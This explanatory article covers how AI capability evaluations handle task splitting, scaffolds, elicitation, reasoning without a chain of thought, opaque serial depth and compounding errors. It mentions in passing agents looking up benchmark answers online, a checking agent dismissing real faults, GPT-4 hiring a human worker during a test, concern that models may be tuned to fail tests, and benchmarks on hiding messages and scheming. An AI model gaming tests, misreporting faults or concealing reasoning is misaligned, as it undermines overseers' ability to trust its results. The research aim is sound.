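# Splitting long tasks into parts when testing what an AI model can do unaided

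## What does it mean for a model to do a task unaided?

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers, governments and outside researchers evaluate these models by giving them tasks and grading the results. They often want to know what a model can do unaided, with no person doing part of the work. This is hard to establish for long tasks. A model that fails to write a long program in a single answer can often complete it if someone or something splits the job into pieces, requests each piece separately and joins the results. Whether the model then wrote the program unaided depends on who or what split the job and joined the results, and on what else the model received along the way.

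### Tokens, calls and scaffolds

A model reads and writes tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, produces one token. The software that serves the model adds that token to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the response ends. A request and its response make up one model call.

Two limits apply to every call. The context window is all the text the model can draw on while generating a response, including the response itself. In *Context windows*, Anthropic compares it to a working memory and warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows. The output limit caps the length of a single response. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a context window of one million tokens and an output limit of 128,000 tokens for that model, which was released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists almost the same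 figures. Anthropic estimates that 200,000 tokens hold about 500 pages of text, or about 400 tokens per page.

Now take a program of 2,000 lines that runs a small lending library. It keeps track of members, books, loans and fines, and it consists of eight files. At a rough ten tokens a line it comes to 20,000 tokens, or some fifty pages, so it would fit into a single response six times over. Suppose that a certain model nonetheless cannot write it correctly in one answer. The model produces all 2,000 lines and they look fine, but the program crashes, because the file for fines calls a function that the file for loans never defined. When the same model writes one file per call, with the finished files in its context window, every file comes out right and the program runs. Lack of room was not the problem. (The example is invented and nothing hangs on the number; the strongest models of late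 2026 would probably need a far bigger program before they tripped.)

One-pass generation means writing the whole program in one call. Split generation, also called "chunked" or "decomposed" generation, means writing it in segments over several calls and joining the outputs.

Requiring a model to generate its answer in one pass does not settle whether it may first reason in writing. This written reasoning, called a chain of thought, is a setting in current products. Anthropic offers a mode in which Claude decides for each request whether to think and how much, while OpenAI lists five levels of reasoning effort for GPT-6 Astra, from low to max. The reasoning consists of ordinary tokens and takes up room in the response. A model that spends 60,000 tokens planning the library program before writing it still produces it in one call, but works under very different conditions from a model that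 must start writing the program immediately.

On its own, a model keeps no memory between calls and cannot run anything. It can request a tool, such as a web search or a code interpreter, but another program has to carry out the request and return the result (Hugging Face, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, 2026). This program, called the scaffold or harness, prompts the model, runs its tools, stores its notes and passes outputs from one call to the next. The terms have no settled meanings. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and memory that shape what the model works from, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model, but acknowledges that many products use "harness" for everything except the model. The broad sense is more useful for deciding who did the work, since everything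 it covers comes from outside the model.

An agent is a model together with a scaffold, or harness, that lets it act over many steps. An agent's score therefore measures how well the model and scaffold work together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

### Kinds of aid

"Unaided" has no single meaning, because very different kinds of things can be added to a bare request. Few people would say that a programmer who thinks on paper and runs a compiler has had help, but most would say so if a colleague drew up the list of files and then found the bug. Models get both kinds of addition, often in the same test.

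| Aid | In the library program | Who or what supplies it | What a success then shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | The model plans the files before writing any code | The model, within a token budget that the tester sets | The model can do the task in one call if it has room to reason |
| Tools | The model runs its code and reads the error messages | The tester picks the tools; the model decides when to use them | The model can do the task with those tools, which may include looking up the answer |
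| A scaffold that restarts or splits the work | A general program asks the model for a list of files, then for each file in a fresh call | Software that people wrote in advance for tasks of many kinds | Model and scaffold together can do the task with nobody stepping in |
| A split designed by people | A programmer lists the eight files and what each must contain | A person who understands this particular task | The model can do the parts; whether it could have found the split stays open |
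| Checking and retries | Tests reject a broken program and the model tries again | The model, a second model, or people who wrote the tests | The model can reach a right answer in so many attempts, given something that recognises one |
| Hints or corrections from a person | Someone points out that the file for fines calls a missing function | A person watching the run | The person and the model can do the task together |

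The differences between the rows are gradual. The same list of eight files can come from the model, a general scaffold or a programmer, and the finished program may look identical in all three cases, so only a record of the run can be used to tell them apart.

An engineer at Anthropic described a real case of this in March 2026. The company's earlier scaffold for long coding jobs required the user to write a detailed specification. The engineer replaced that step with a planner, a model instructed to expand a prompt of one to four sentences into a full specification. A second agent built the application one feature at a time, and a third clicked through the running result and sent back faults. From a one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games, the planner drew up sixteen features spread over ten rounds of work. The game that came out had flaws, but the engineer could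 play it. A single agent with the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the same sentence had produced an editor that looked plausible and a game that responded to no input, because the code linking the game's characters to its engine was broken. (The three-agent run cost more than twenty times as much.)

Nobody supplied the split in that run, but people had put a good deal of work into the scaffold beforehand. The checking agent at first found real faults and then dismissed them, and the engineer spent several rounds reading its logs and rewriting its instructions wherever its judgement differed from the engineer's own. The transcript does not show this kind of help. The planner, the split and the checker were also introduced together, so the comparison cannot show how much the split alone contributed.

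The help a model needs also changes from one model to the next. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer kept the planner and the checker but removed the feature-by-feature rounds, expecting the newer model to keep a long build coherent without them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes the general point that a scaffold is built on assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and that those assumptions become outdated.

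Retries can also hide help from a person. Evaluators often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model wrote a working library program in one pass a fifth of the time, and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would yield at least one working program with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But the ten programs are of little use until something picks out a good one. A person who writes tests for this adds outside knowledge of what the right program has to do, which tests written by the model would not add. A person who tries all ten programs and keeps the best has also done part of the job. For products whose users expect the same quality every time, Anthropic gives the opposite measure, the probability that all k attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds in 75% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, three attempts will all succeed about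 42% of the time, and at least one will succeed about 98% of the time.

Tools can change what a task tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, examined transcripts of agents working on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, and found that some had solved challenges by finding answers or walkthroughs online. SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair real faults in open-source software, has a similar weakness. Agents need internet access to install components, but they can also use it to fetch the repair from a later version of the software. NIST therefore advises evaluators to standardise what agents may use on each benchmark.

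Corrections from people are easy to overlook because they're a normal part of how agents work. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's description of agents that pause for human feedback at checkpoints or when they get stuck. This is sensible design for a product, but the feedback can invalidate a claim about what the model can do unaided. A person can tell the model in one sentence that the file for fines calls a missing function, and finding that out may have been the hardest part of the task.

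### Three questions that evaluators ask

The right test conditions depend on what the evaluator wants to learn. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises outside testers to grade all models the same way but to be flexible about how the models generate their answers (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). Using identical prompts and settings is a good way to test whether a given prompt works better for one model than another, but it works less well for testing what a model can do, because a prompt that happens to work badly for one model reveals little about what that model could do.

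To find out what the bare model does, an evaluator sends one request, allows no tools, fixes the reasoning setting and takes the first answer. The model fails on the library program under these conditions. This is a clean result, useful for comparing models and for studying what the network itself can compute, but it doesn't show that nobody will get a working program out of this model.

Evaluators now more often ask what a model can do inside a general scaffold, with no people helping. An instruction to plan the files, write them one at a time and run the tests is general because it would work for almost any program, whereas one that names the eight files would work only for this program and would contain part of the solution. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gave a workable way to tell the two apart in guidelines of March 2024. If a model fails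 because it lacks a fact that one standing piece of text could supply for every task, such as today's date or how its tools work, METR regards the failure as spurious and has the evaluator fix it. If the model lacks a hint specific to one task, METR regards the failure as real. Evaluators may try to fix real failures while they improve the agent on practice tasks, but not when they score it on the separate tasks that count.

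Finally, there is what a determined person could get the model to do, given time to rewrite the prompts, build a better scaffold or fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). The work evaluators do to find this out is called elicitation. But under the definition from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, elicitation only has to bring out ability at the level relevant to what the test measures, which may be ordinary reliability rather than the upper bound.

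METR's example protocol shows why safety evaluators have good reason to care most about the scaffolded agent and the determined user. It was written for systems that can carry out substantial harmful tasks from end to end without people being the bottleneck. People may still be involved. Someone may steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and prompt or fine-tune it for a harmful purpose. The system may also obtain human help by its own efforts, for instance by hiring someone (in a 2023 test, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit). A system meets the condition if the work still gets done when no capable person is steering it. A thief has no reason to stop at one request and one answer, so the bare model's failure on a long task offers very little reassurance.

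METR gives two further reasons for measuring what a model can be made to do. First, even if a widely available model can't be stolen, many users will try many approaches, and it is hard to predict the most that clever prompting and tooling might achieve. Second, an outside evaluator may worry that a developer has adjusted the model to fail the test tasks specifically while keeping most of the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes this harder to hide. METR therefore asks for the best scaffold available, with at least a chain of thought, a command line whose output the model can see, and a way to handle tasks too long for the context window. This makes several entries in the table of aids minimum conditions of the test. The protocol also sets a compute budget of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task.

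Reachable capability needs some limit, since any model can "write" the library program if a person dictates it. METR's limit is what another team could achieve quickly and predictably. At the end of the evaluation, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. If a developer's own team spends a month trying to improve them without large gains, METR counts that as moderately good evidence that nobody else will get such gains without a large effort. It grants that the team may have missed a simple trick, and that progress on agents elsewhere may make the gains easy later. This seems a reasonable standard, although METR offered the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation by them. The International Network's guidance of July 2026, which largely leaves agents aside, still refers readers to METR's protocol.

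When a run on the scored tasks hits a spurious failure, METR's guidelines let the evaluator repair the fault and rerun the task, patch over it and let the agent continue from that point, or count the run as a success. The score may therefore include runs that no agent finished alone. It is defensible as an estimate of what a determined user could reach with an obvious fix, but it is not a rate of end-to-end success, meaning completion of the whole task from its original starting point without help. METR acknowledges that evaluators overestimate a model when they mistake real failures for spurious ones, and underestimate it when an easily fixable weakness never shows up as a specific failure they could correct.

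Who the determined user is also matters. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires signatories to match their elicitation to both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The code's examples of what to adapt include scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and the amount of computation the model may use per answer. A scaffold that only a leading laboratory could build is relevant if the likely users include such a laboratory or someone who has stolen from one.

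Some dangers come from a person using the model, so testing the model unaided is the wrong way to measure them. METR's protocol, for example, does not cover models that cannot do general computer work by themselves but could, through advice or technical insight, greatly increase the number of people able to engineer a pandemic. Evaluators study this kind of danger by giving people the model and measuring how much better they do than people with, say, only an internet search.

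## How much can a model do without writing out its reasoning?

The strictest test gives a bare model no tools and no chain of thought, so the first token it produces has to be the answer. Suppose that five members of the lending library hold one book each. The model receives a list of forty swaps (Ana swaps with Ben, Ben swaps with Carla, and so on) and has to name the person who ends up with the atlas. A person would go down the list one swap at a time, keeping track of who has the atlas, but the model has to get from the list to the name in a single forward pass.

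### Why a forward pass runs out of steps

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. In each layer, every token's position uses a mechanism called attention to gather information from earlier positions, then processes it. All positions do this in parallel, so the model can take in forty swaps at once. But the layers run one after another, and their number is fixed however long the list is. The network could save steps by combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, but even this takes more rounds as the list grows.

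A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate results. If it writes down who holds the atlas after each swap, that token becomes input to the first layer, and the next forward pass can start from it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) points out that a standard transformer has no other way to carry a result from a late layer back to an early one.

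*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys theoretical results on how much a chain of thought adds to what a transformer can compute. Without one, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve these problems for inputs of any length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. If the chain of thought can also grow as a power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which covers most of what people call efficient computation.

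How much written reasoning helps a transformer depends on the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input length adds very little. A number proportional to the input length is enough to run any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input once while keeping track of which of a fixed set of states it is in. Tracking the swaps is one such task, with 120 states for the 120 ways of distributing five books. In their proof, a transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each step of the machine. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) instead orders the gates of a large circuit so that each depends only on earlier ones. Working out any single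 gate from what is already written then needs only a shallow computation.

These theorems assume that the number of layers stays fixed while the input grows without limit, and that the precision of the numbers inside the network grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The positive results of Merrill and Sabharwal also use an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified normalisation step. They show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The gap itself depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than polynomial time, which nobody had proved when Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026. So the theory gives a good reason to expect that writing out the reasoning helps once a problem is long enough, but we can't use it to predict whether a particular model will lose track of the atlas after ten swaps or ten thousand.

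### Measuring immediate answers

In *Think Fast*, a June 2026 paper that extends earlier work by Ryan Greenblatt, a team of twenty-one researchers including Greenblatt tried to measure how much models can do without writing out their reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff describe the tests in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The team tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use and safety-related skills such as hiding messages in text. Some questions called for a single token, others for a longer answer or a series of actions. The main trend is based mostly on the short answers, which leave the least room for models to slip in written reasoning.

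To block reasoning, the team wrote a prompt for each benchmark and restricted the output format. On one command-line benchmark, the prompt also forbade code comments and planning inside print statements, since a model could otherwise reason there.

The team then measured or estimated how long each question takes a person with a calculator, paper and pencil but no language model. Some benchmarks came with measured times, and for others the researchers ran small trials. For the rest, they showed Claude Opus 4.7 examples of human times and asked it to estimate. Their second measure was the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older model, used in any successful attempt out of eight. They dropped any question that o3-mini never solved.

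From these data they calculated each model's time horizon, the human time at which the model succeeds on half the tasks. The method, which they took from METR, fits a logistic curve. If t is the human time, the curve gives the probability of success as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·ln t + b)),

where a is negative, because longer tasks are harder. The 50% horizon is the time at which a·ln t + b equals zero, or t = e^(−b/a). To estimate the uncertainty, the team repeated the calculation 10,000 times on resampled benchmarks, questions and runs.

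GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes, or about 1,500 of o3-mini's reasoning tokens. Across the models, the time horizon doubled every 373 days (95% interval 167 to 691), and the token horizon doubled every 437 days (341 to 571). The second interval is narrower partly because the team did not model uncertainty in the token counts.

Ward and colleagues compare this with METR's doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which agents could use a chain of thought. The two trends are similar until GPT-4 and then diverge, so Ward and colleagues conclude that most gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning. This is plausible and fits the theory. But METR's tasks are long software jobs with tools, while the headline tasks here are mostly short questions, so the chain of thought isn't the only difference between the two trends. Also, 182 days is just inside the interval of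 167 to 691 days.

The method used to measure this trend soon proved unreliable for GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up by members of the same project, ran the model on 37 of the benchmarks, and it scored at least 98% on ten of them. Without a chain of thought, it scored 77% on competition mathematics, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5, and 55% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, compared with 1%. In the paper, the usual fit on the short-answer tasks gives a 50% horizon of two and a half hours but an 80% horizon of only one minute. The 50% point is hard to locate on such a flat curve, and its interval runs from 13 minutes to beyond the longest tasks in the suite.

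To get a usable figure, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimated horizon to about 19 minutes. They judge that it lies between eight minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. One critic replied that nothing in the data supports a score of zero, that Astra might well manage half of a new set of tasks lasting two to four hours, and that the safe conclusion is a horizon above eight minutes. The critic seems right about the upper end. Even so, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* notes that the UK's AI Security Institute arrived at 30 minutes on mathematics alone, and that the median forecast in *Think Fast* had been seven minutes by 2028.

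### Filler tokens and opaque serial depth

An immediate answer can also improve when the prompt contains more text, even text with no information in it. In the work that *Think Fast* extends, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45% on about 900 fairly easy competition problems without a chain of thought. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem raised the score to 51%, and repeating the problem several times had the same effect. Rows of dots and mock Latin worked about as well as numbers. Describing the filler as a distraction in the prompt made no difference, which suggests that the model wasn't simply responding to encouragement. Models released before 2024 had shown no such gain without special training.

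GPT-6 Astra gains more. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that counting to 500 raised the model's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points, with no reasoning tokens on any run. But on numerical questions about strategic scheming, counting to ten lowered its score by 14 points.

Unlike a chain of thought, filler is not written by the model. The tokens are in the input from the start and carry no results back to the first layer. They do give the network more positions at which to compute in parallel, and later positions can use what earlier ones have computed, one layer further up. Repeating the question may also help because a transformer's positions can only look backwards, so each word in the second copy can draw on the whole question. Both methods give the model more computation but don't let it carry out a longer sequence of steps.

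Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that a model can carry out between one readable point, such as a written token, and the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it using circuits whose gates each do one simple operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds. A toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output therefore has a depth of at most 9. The first hidden layer takes two steps (multiply, then apply a threshold function), the second takes four (multiply, add in two rounds, then apply the function again), and the output takes three (multiply, then add in two rounds).

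For four of Google's open Gemma 3 models, the same method gives upper bounds on depth of 4,490 steps for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. These are upper bounds because a shallower circuit might compute the same thing. Doubling the length of the text adds only eight steps to the smallest model's bound. If a model instead passed its internal state from one step to the next without turning it into words, the depth would multiply with every such step.

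In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) proposed a more specific but fairly permissive rule for which points count as readable. Under this rule, a chain of thought still counts after ordinary further training, even if that training makes it hard to follow. They found that depth has grown slowly in open models. Their organisation, Redwood Research, puts the depth of every open model with a chain of thought below 17,000, and would be surprised to find a closed one at more than twice that.

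Depth limits what an immediate answer can contain, but it poorly predicts the answer's quality. Raschka reports in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* that OpenAI's chief scientist has put Astra's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The news site The Information reported that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its intermediate results through the same layers more than once, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. Looping adds sequential steps. For example, one small open model runs its 22 layers twice, which gives it a depth of 44. But even if depth had doubled since GPT-4, that alone would not explain why the horizon rose from about three minutes for GPT-5.5 to perhaps twenty for Astra. Unless the tests are measuring something else, part of the explanation must be that Astra uses its available steps better.

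### Are these models reasoning, and for how long?

These benchmark scores might reflect memory, since a model that saw a competition problem and its answer during training can answer it without reasoning. Ward and colleagues accept that some of their benchmarks test recall. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, suspected that recall explained Astra's results and wrote new questions to check. One asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. Finding the inventor means identifying Albert Einstein's birth city, the longest river flowing through it, the national capital farthest down that river, and the person that capital's airport is named after. Subramani also asked shorter versions that start further along the chain, each 20 or 50 times, and checked that neither model used any reasoning tokens.

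| The question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |

Nobody could have memorised the answers to these questions, but a model needs to have memorised the facts that lead to them. Astra's accuracy falls as the chain gets longer, as you would expect if the model works through the links and sometimes gets one wrong. The lower rows are also a small example of a human splitting a task, because whoever writes "Belgrade" in the prompt has already done part of it. Subramani estimates that people who know the facts would need less than two minutes for the questions Astra gets wrong. A single horizon of 20 minutes therefore hides a lot of variation. On individual benchmarks where the fit was usable, Astra's horizon ranged from 15 seconds for a type of number puzzle to more than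 two hours for spotting sabotage in records of an agent's actions.

The benchmark in *Beyond Chains of Thought* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2025) guards against memorised answers in another way, by having models show their conclusion through the language of their reply. A typical item tells the model to answer an unrelated question in German if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English otherwise. On 4,000 such items, GPT-4.5 chose the right language about 75% of the time, the best of 18 models. In a control where English was correct, the models averaged 86.5%, which Hagendorff and Fabi take as evidence against shortcuts. This is weak evidence on its own, because a model that always replied in English would score 100%. High scores on both versions are more convincing, but Hagendorff and Fabi acknowledge that they can't tell when a model falls back on surface cues.

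The human times are a weaker point because many were estimated by a language model, and errors in them shift every horizon. When *Think Fast* used only questions with measured times, the doubling time changed only from 373 to 349 days, but the upper end of its interval rose from 691 to 1,883 days, or about five years. Growth in horizons is still reasonably well supported, but a doubling time of one year is much less certain. The horizon lengths themselves are also uncertain. GPT-5.5's three-minute horizon has an interval from 50 seconds to about an hour, and the headline set contains hardly any tasks that take people longer than half an hour.

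Developers train reasoning models to think before they answer, so a prompt that forbids this is unfamiliar to them. Ward and colleagues expect this to lower the scores, and they treat their figures as a lower bound on what the models can do without written reasoning. The gains from filler support this view, since a trivial change to the prompt brought out ability that the plain test had missed. The prompt's effect on scores also makes models harder to compare. The Astra runs used a system prompt chosen for that model, so part of its lead over GPT-5.5 could come from better elicitation.

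Blocking the chain of thought restricts a model much less when the answer is long. On programming problems from the competition site Codeforces, GPT-5.5 solved 54% and Astra 79% with no reasoning before the code. Each line of a program goes back into the model as it writes the next, so the code itself can hold intermediate results. Writing the 20,000-token library program takes 20,000 forward passes, even if the model starts immediately. A shortage of sequential steps can still cause problems at particular points, such as when the first file has to provide functions that the other seven will need and the model has planned none of them. But this shortage can't be the only reason long one-pass attempts fail, because errors also build up over a long answer.

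## Why do models fail long tasks whose single steps they can do?

Suppose a model gets each line of the library program right 99.9% of the time, and a single wrong line breaks the program. The model will then get all 2,000 lines right in only about 14% of attempts. At 99.99% per line, it will succeed in about 82% of attempts. So a difference in accuracy that is hard to notice on single lines can determine whether the whole program usually works.

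### How errors add up

The per-step success rate, p, is the probability that a model gets one step right, given a correct state to start from. Assume that p is the same for every step, that the steps are independent, and that the model never repairs a mistake. The probabilities then multiply, so a task of s steps succeeds with probability

P = p^s.

Setting P to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the length that the model completes half the time:

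s = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and about 693 at p = 0.999. For p close to 1, this length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, 1 − p, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Better than even odds require shorter tasks. At p = 0.99, the model completes 22 steps 80% of the time.

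*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to explain how progress can seem to stall on short tests while models manage ever longer tasks. A model that completes a one-step task half the time has p = 50%. For the length of task it completes half the time to double five times, p has to rise to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and then 98%. Each gain is smaller than the last, so scores on a test of single steps would level off.

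The assumptions behind the formula rarely hold exactly. A model that runs its program and reads the error messages can repair a mistake, which raises its chances above p^s. Steps also differ in difficulty. If a model succeeds only half the time on one step of a 100-step task, improving on the other 99 can't raise its chance of completing the task above 50%.

The per-step success rate, p, can also differ between runs. Suppose a model reads the task correctly in half its runs and then never makes a mistake, while in the other half it succeeds at each step 98% of the time. Its average success rate on the first step is 99%, so the formula predicts that 37% of runs will get through 100 steps without failing. The true figure is 57%, because the half that read the task correctly never fail. p can also change during a run, and detecting that takes an experiment.

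### Testing execution on its own

Long tasks usually require planning and knowledge as well as careful execution, so a failure could come from any of the three. Sinha and colleagues removed the need for planning and knowledge by supplying both. For the knowledge, they gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. Each turn, they supplied one or more of these words as the plan, and the model had to look up the numbers, add them to a running total and report the new total.

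Seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families did this with one word per turn and no chain of thought. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If its success rate per turn had been constant, it would have been at most about 95.5%, which is too low for a nearly perfect start. Accuracy on single turns did decline as the runs went on. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although most of the models started out about equally accurate.

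The models stayed almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy slipped when they had to add each new number to a running total, and it slipped further when they also had to look the number up.

This is a compositionality gap, the amount by which the success rate on a whole task falls short of the product of the success rates on its parts. If a model looked up numbers correctly 99% of the time and added correctly 99% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would do both correctly about 98% of the time. If it did both correctly only 90% of the time, the gap would be eight points. Sinha and colleagues attribute the gap to having to keep track of the total while doing something else, which neither part requires when tested alone.

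The decline over many turns might come from the growing amount of text in the context window or from the mistakes in that text. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the record of earlier turns with one that contained a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. When the record had no errors, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. As the share of wrong totals rose, accuracy fell in the largest models too.

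Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, which teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of wrong sums is another wrong sum. Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to reach right answers rather than produce likely text, or because the setup deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, so they worked out each turn afresh. Telling ordinary models to think step by step did not remove the effect.

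However, self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B failed half its runs within 15 turns, since only correct steps come before the first mistake in a run. The effect matters in tasks where a mistake can be repaired, as in most programming. It makes repair harder because a model that has written one faulty function becomes more likely to write another.

Several obvious remedies did little. Instructions to recheck the previous total helped the Gemma models at first, but the checking filled their context windows sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. Taking a majority vote among many immediate answers helped far less than using the same number of tokens on a chain of thought. Deleting old turns from the context did help, but that works only on tasks where the latest total is all the model needs.

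The researchers also looked for the longest list of words that a model could add up correctly in a single turn at least 80% of the time. With no chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open models of the time, failed on lists of more than six words. Reasoning models did far better. The last column below applies the formula to their results.

| Model, with written reasoning | Words added correctly 80% of the time | Implied error rate per word |
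|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ in accuracy by less than a fifth of a percentage point per word, yet GPT-5 can handle a list eighteen times as long. The measured list lengths are approximate because each frontier model had only 20 to 50 runs. The task is also not fully sequential, since a model can add a list in batches and combine the results. Sinha and colleagues consider success on it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, because those offer many possible actions and often more than one good plan.

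### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

A few months earlier, a team at Apple had drawn a much harsher conclusion from similar failures. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on four puzzles that they could enlarge at will:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the model moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
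- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space, in (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

The main comparisons used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models, with and without written reasoning. Each could generate up to 64,000 tokens, had no tools and had to list every move. A simulator checked the list, and one wrong move failed the attempt. There were 25 attempts at each size.

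On small puzzles, models without written reasoning did at least as well as models with it. On medium ones, written reasoning helped. Beyond a certain size, accuracy dropped to about zero either way. For the reasoning models, this drop began at seven or eight disks in Tower of Hanoi, which take 127 and 255 moves. In River Crossing, it began at only three pairs, which take 11 moves.

When Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping into the prompt, the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They also found that as puzzles approached the size at which a model collapsed, its reasoning became shorter, although it had plenty of tokens left. They took all this as a sign of fundamental limits on how these models reason.

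Even a constant per-step success rate can produce a sudden collapse, though, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of solving the puzzle. DeepSeek-R1 solved eight disks in 18.2% of attempts. On that assumption, it should solve nine disks about 3% of the time, and the Apple team found that it collapsed at nine.

To address the suggestion that random slips accumulate over long lists, the team ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. It collapsed slightly earlier than before. This rules out random token choice as the cause, but errors could still have added up, because a model can compute a wrong move without any randomness.

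But a constant error rate doesn't explain everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the 31 moves of a five-disk puzzle and made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but with twelve disks it went wrong before move 50. If the error rate were constant, the number of disks wouldn't affect where the first mistake came. The shorter reasoning may be part of the cause. On large puzzles, models tend to go straight to listing the moves without writing down the position after each one, so they have to reconstruct the position from the list every time.

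The experiment with the supplied algorithm is good evidence of a failure in execution for only one of its two puzzles, Tower of Hanoi. The pseudocode for that puzzle determines every move, and the algorithm was very likely in the models' training data. If having it in the prompt didn't help, the models probably failed at execution, which is how Sinha and colleagues interpret the result. The pseudocode for Checker Jumping only describes a search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends, so a model that followed it would still have to find the solution.

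River Crossing is a different case because errors have little chance to accumulate over 11 moves. In one published attempt with only two pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected three legal positions as violations of the rule, then missed a real violation and said its answer was correct. These were errors in applying the rule, unrelated to the length of the task.

### Lawsen's reply

The best-known rebuttal is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. It makes three main objections.

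One reason models failed the Tower of Hanoi puzzle was that the full answer exceeded their token limit. At about ten tokens per move, a complete list of moves for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, and the models were limited to 64,000. Models also sometimes stopped on purpose. In an independent rerun of the puzzle, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer short. Grading only on whether the list is complete doesn't distinguish stopping on purpose from being unable to continue.

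The rebuttal also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The Apple team had set such puzzles and marked every attempt as a failure.

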